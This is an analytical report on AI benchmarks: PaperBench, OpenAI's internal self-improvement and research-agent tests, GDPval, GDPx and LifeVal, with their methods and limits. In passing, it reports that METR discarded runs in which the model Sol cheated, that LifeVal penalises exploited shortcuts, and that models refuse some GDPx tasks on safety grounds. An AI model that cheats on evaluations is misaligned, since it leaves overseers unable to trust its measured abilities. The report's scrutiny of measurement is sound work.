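PaperBench also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers, and the one with the best result after a week continued. On the three papers that received 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison favoured the humans in one respect, since it set the best of three people against o1's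 average. The humans could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so 41.4% is not an unaided human score.

Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus grading, so OpenAI offered a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which checks whether the code looks correct but never runs it. On this version o1 scored 43.4%, and its scores correlated only weakly with those on the full test (r = 0.48). Outside researchers have still adopted it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, uses a small subset of Code-Dev and limits agents to an hour. Such results provide little evidence of whether an agent can reproduce a finding.

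### What replaced them in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI had offered both MLE-bench and PaperBench as measures for its Preparedness Framework. By April 2026, the self-improvement tests in the GPT-5.5 system card did not include PaperBench and used only 30 MLE-bench contests. OpenAI had chosen these from the smaller and shorter contests for interest and variety, so medal rates on them are not comparable with the original 16.9%. The card reports that GPT-5.5 did better on them than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

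The other three tests in the card come from OpenAI's own work:

- Monorepo-Bench asks a model to make changes to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests grade the result. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models.
- The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation has 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 led with 50.5%, not significantly above GPT-5.4 Thinking.
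- OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best score was 5.8%, by the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI concluded that these results ruled out High capability in self-improvement, although its statement refers to GPT-5.4 Thinking, apparently a leftover from an earlier card. The last test supports that conclusion best, because models solved almost none of its 20 problems. But a score of 5.8% means about one problem solved, which is too few to rank models reliably.

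Private tasks resemble the work that OpenAI wants to monitor, and their solutions are less likely to appear in public training data. But outsiders cannot inspect them for faults, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro, or run other companies' models on them.

In July 2026 OpenAI added an internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol had also done part of the training for Luna, a smaller model, from a brief prompt. It found training settings, chose the processors and ran the training script. OpenAI still judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached the High level.

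METR (2026) ran its own tests of Sol and, after discarding attempts in which the model cheated, estimated that it could complete tasks that take people about 71 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider the measurement robust. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, so the check was not wholly independent. By November, METR's researchers described abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

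### Measuring agents on OpenAI's own research

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing figures on the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents in their daily work. The first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

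OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If those failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

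The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

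Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the last figure, 25%, as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the weakness, because the 25% counts only successes without human intervention, and agents may have completed some of the other tasks with help.

These figures come from real research, which is less tidy than a Kaggle contest. But the tasks change from month to month, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents the jobs that agents do well, success rates would rise even without better models. The September report suggests the opposite, that researchers are handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length accounts for some of that change, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI would need to give old and new models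 the same tasks to tell how much of a change in success rates comes from better agents rather than different assignments.

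## Tests judged against professionals' work: GDPval and economic value

OpenAI built GDPval to cover the everyday work that exams and coding contests leave out. Much professional work has no single right answer; two lawyers can write different good briefs from the same facts. So in GDPval, people from an occupation compare a model's work with a professional's.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks

GDPval takes its name from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they looked for the five occupations that earned the most in total wages and involved mostly digital work. They had GPT-4o classify each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US government database O*NET, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60%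 of its tasks were digital, after weighting for factors such as importance and frequency.

This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year (retail trade has only four of the occupations). They range from lawyers and software developers to nurses and concierges. OpenAI placed each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, so some of the groupings look odd. Private detectives, for example, come under retail trade.

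Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, a total of 220. Half of the public tasks take a professional five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

### From brief to blind comparison

OpenAI drew on nursing care plans, among other kinds of work. To turn a care plan into a task, a nurse writes a request, attaches any files needed to carry it out, and supplies a finished plan. OpenAI's models screen the task for problems, such as being too simple. At least three people then review it. A generalist checks that it meets the project's rules, another nurse checks that it is typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it from the material provided, and a third reviewer asks for changes until it is good enough.

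The model receives the same request and files and produces its own plan. Another nurse then sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled plans, and ranks the plans. This takes over an hour on average. For the launch results, each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, made by xAI, occasionally called itself Grok.

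The graders also often disagreed. Two graders judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Two people choosing a winner by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of their ratings. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, though the disagreements partly average out over 1,980 comparisons.

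### What a wins-or-ties rate means

GDPval's headline score is the wins-or-ties rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. If there are any ties, a rate of 50% means the model lost more comparisons than it won. For example, a model that wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50 has a rate of 50%, even though graders preferred the professional's work 20 more times than the model's. With 20 ties, the two would be equal at 40 wins each, a rate of 60%.

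A score of 85% means that graders preferred the professional's work in only 15% of comparisons, a strong result against experienced people. But a job includes much that GDPval does not test, so the score doesn't mean that the model could do 85% of a nurse's job. The model's work could also contain errors and still count toward the 85%, because graders only had to find it no worse than the professional's, which may have had errors too.

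The rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. Experts most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of cases, including the roughly 3% they rated catastrophic. That category is for harmful errors, such as a wrong diagnosis.

### Scores from September 2025 to April 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Over half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A better scaffold and a prompt telling it to check its formatting and correctness together raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of the improvement on GDPval may therefore come from tidier documents rather than better professional judgment, though clients care about presentation too.

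Seven months later, the scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) were much higher:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The top five models are within five points of each other, and the Pro versions, which OpenAI sells as more accurate, score slightly below the ordinary ones. If these results come from the 220 public tasks, a different choice of tasks could easily shift a score by two points, so the order of the OpenAI models is weak evidence of which is better.

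Patwardhan and colleagues listed the lack of an "upper limit" as an advantage of GDPval, because they could replace the human work used for comparison with work from increasingly strong models. But if models are still compared with the same human work, the score cannot exceed 100%, and better models have little room left to pull ahead.

### What the tasks leave out

At the launch, Tejal Patwardhan told Axios, in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), that OpenAI could finally measure "how our models perform in the real world". The paper describes a narrower test, which has no physical work and leaves out tasks that require proprietary software, personal data, conversation with other people or much unwritten knowledge. The model gets no feedback from a client and no chance to revise. GDPval also tells the model what to produce, whereas a lawyer, in OpenAI's example,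 might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right response.

The instructions are also detailed, though graders rated 89% of the public tasks as about as clear as they would expect at work. To see how much the detail helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing guidance such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

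*GDPval* later described its tasks more precisely. The 2025 abstract refers to "real-world economically valuable tasks". Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) changed this to "knowledge-work tasks" in the abstract when they presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, and Patwardhan and colleagues used "digital knowledge-work tasks" in another version. The title still contains "Real-World Economically Valuable Tasks".

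### Speed and cost

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that leading models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that these figures covered only the model's running time and price, not the human work of checking and correcting. The GDPval paper estimates speed and cost with that work included, assuming that an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough.

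| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without review | Speed gain with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it would have made the expert slower, because so much of its work needed redoing.

An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task alone. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its work takes another 109. In the 61% of cases where the work isn't good enough, the expert spends a further 404 minutes doing the task, which adds an average of 246 minutes across all tasks. The total is about 360 minutes, so GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. Counting review and rework also reduces the cost gain from 474 times to 1.18 times. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 until it produces something acceptable, the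 gains rise to 1.39 times for speed and 1.63 times for cost.

Better models improve these figures, but review time limits the improvement. Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the same formula, with the other numbers unchanged, gives a speed gain of about 2.3 times. Even a model whose work was always acceptable would give a gain of only about 3.6 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking it. To get near 100 times, people would have to stop reviewing most of the work.

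The estimate understates the savings in some ways, because professionals' own work often needs review too and an expert can often correct a flawed draft instead of starting again. It also overstates them by omitting the cost of catastrophic mistakes, a few of which could cancel the savings from many good results. OpenAI has since recommended, in *A scorecard for the AI age*, measuring the full cost of a successful outcome, including repeated attempts and human review.

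### Whether GDPval measures economic value

Patwardhan and colleagues put a dollar value on each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The median value for the public tasks is $175. This measures the cost of the labour, which can differ greatly from the worth of the result. For example, a contract clause that prevents a lawsuit may be worth far more than the lawyer's pay for the hour spent writing it.

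GDP and wages affect only which occupations are in the test. Each occupation in the test supplies the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. An 85% score therefore does not represent 85% of the $3 trillion that these occupations earn.

If GDPval captures something businesses value, they should make more use of new models in the areas where GDPval scores improve most. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), an OpenAI study by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar published on 2 December, tested this using data from ChatGPT's business customers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models grew 3.5 times per active user between April and November, while requests to all models grew 1.4 times.

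The researchers then compared 19 types of department. Those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their use to the advanced models. The correlation was 0.34, which means GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in that shift between departments. Because the sample is so small, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

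Mokski and Sarkar concluded that benchmarks may help forecast use but miss some of what drives it. Use is an imperfect measure of value, since people may switch models because of price, a changed default setting or an employer's encouragement. The study is still a useful check because it compares a benchmark with something outside it.

### The case against choosing tasks by GDP

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to how OpenAI chose the fields GDPval covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET's categories. They argue that AI affects the economy very unevenly and that many tasks are not worth the price of the most capable models, so a test meant to track those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most.

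SemiAnalysis has an interest in this argument, because it publishes a rival test, GDPx. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, but leaves out government and real estate. When GDPx launched on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and later that month GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%. GDPx has far more room than GDPval to separate strong models, though some of its scores are lower because models refuse some tasks on safety grounds.

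The objection is persuasive if the aim is to find the most capable model. But OpenAI also wanted GDPval to inform discussion of how AI might change work in general, so the test has to include ordinary jobs. If models can already do much of a rental clerk's paperwork, that matters to rental clerks, even if a cheap model does it as well as an expensive one.

### LifeVal

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced *LifeVal*, a test of tasks outside paid work, which GDP mostly excludes. It measures how well models help with everyday matters such as finding childcare, managing money and filling in government forms. OpenAI chose the tasks using surveys of how people spend their time and a new survey of 3,995 people about where they would want a personal assistant's help.

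박 (2026) took the LifeVal results from the charts in OpenAI's announcement and posted them on a Korean programmers' forum in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*. Across 169 tasks, the average rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 73.0% for GPT-5.4 and 77.4% for GPT-5.5. It then reached 80.0% with GPT-5.6 and 80.6% with GPT-6 Astra. These are average scores over repeated attempts and may include partial credit, so Astra did not necessarily complete 80.6% of the tasks.

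Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. By the time the public heard of LifeVal, it barely distinguished GPT-5.6 from Astra. At their highest settings, the two scored 82.6% and 82.5%, at an estimated $9.65 and $20.04 per attempt.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), describes a 16-page paper that explains the grading. One grader based on GPT-5.6 checks whether the model did what the task required, and another gives a score of zero if the model exploited a shortcut. Some tasks draw on users' real ChatGPT histories. For example, a model planning a meal has to find an allergy the user mentioned months earlier.

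Because LifeVal uses GPT-5.6 to grade OpenAI's own models, the newest models' scores may be too high. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts less often when it assessed capable OpenAI models. This fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

新智元 also reports an estimate that US consumers would pay $1.7 trillion a year for a perfect assistant to handle 148 such tasks. This estimate bases economic value on what people say they would pay, while GDPval bases it on what workers earn. But people often overstate what they would pay, and no model is a perfect assistant.

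### Private tasks and outside checks

OpenAI used LifeVal internally for a year before announcing it, to track its models and decide what to improve. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that outsiders still lack the full set of tasks, the grading code and the margins of error. 杨 quotes three example scores, ranging from 90.4% to 98.0%, for finding a kindergarten, organising flood volunteers and planning meals for a parent with diabetes. All three are well above Astra's average, so they give little idea of where the models fail.

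As with OpenAI's internal research tests, keeping the tasks private reduces the risk of contamination but rules out most outside checks. A developer can also still train towards its own test. OpenAI raised the GDPval score of an experimental version of GPT-5 by giving it extra training. It also used LifeVal scores to guide development while training its models to use browsers and computers. The models probably became more helpful with everyday tasks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain would carry over to tasks that OpenAI did not choose.

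GDPval has 220 public tasks and 1,100 private ones, a partial compromise between openness and preventing contamination. Anyone can inspect the public tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs its own variant, GDPval-AA. A much higher score on the public tasks than on the private ones would be a sign of contamination, but only OpenAI can make that comparison.

### What OpenAI reports now

The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra leave out SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, SimpleQA, PaperBench and GDPval. GDPval was in the main table for GPT-5.5 in April, and the December study shows that OpenAI also ran it on GPT-5.6.

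Several of the tests in the Astra tables are internal to OpenAI. Astra scored 63.9% on database migration, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 40.9% on data science, compared with 30.5%. Other internal tests cover design, medicinal chemistry and safety. OpenAI also ran some of Anthropic's models on the database migration, data science and design tests, but readers have to trust that it set up those runs fairly.

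The tables also include many outside tests, and a competitor's model scores higher than Astra on some of them. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI also continues to publish its own tests. In June, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presented a test of life-science research, and the tables include Astra's score on it. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark developed with more than 80 mental health professionals.

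For cybersecurity, OpenAI also tried to limit contamination by using new material. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have learned about older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a version from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drop is not a measure of memorisation. But Astra's score was about seven times Sol's on the new version, compared with 1.3 times on the original, and the new version leaves room for later models to score higher.
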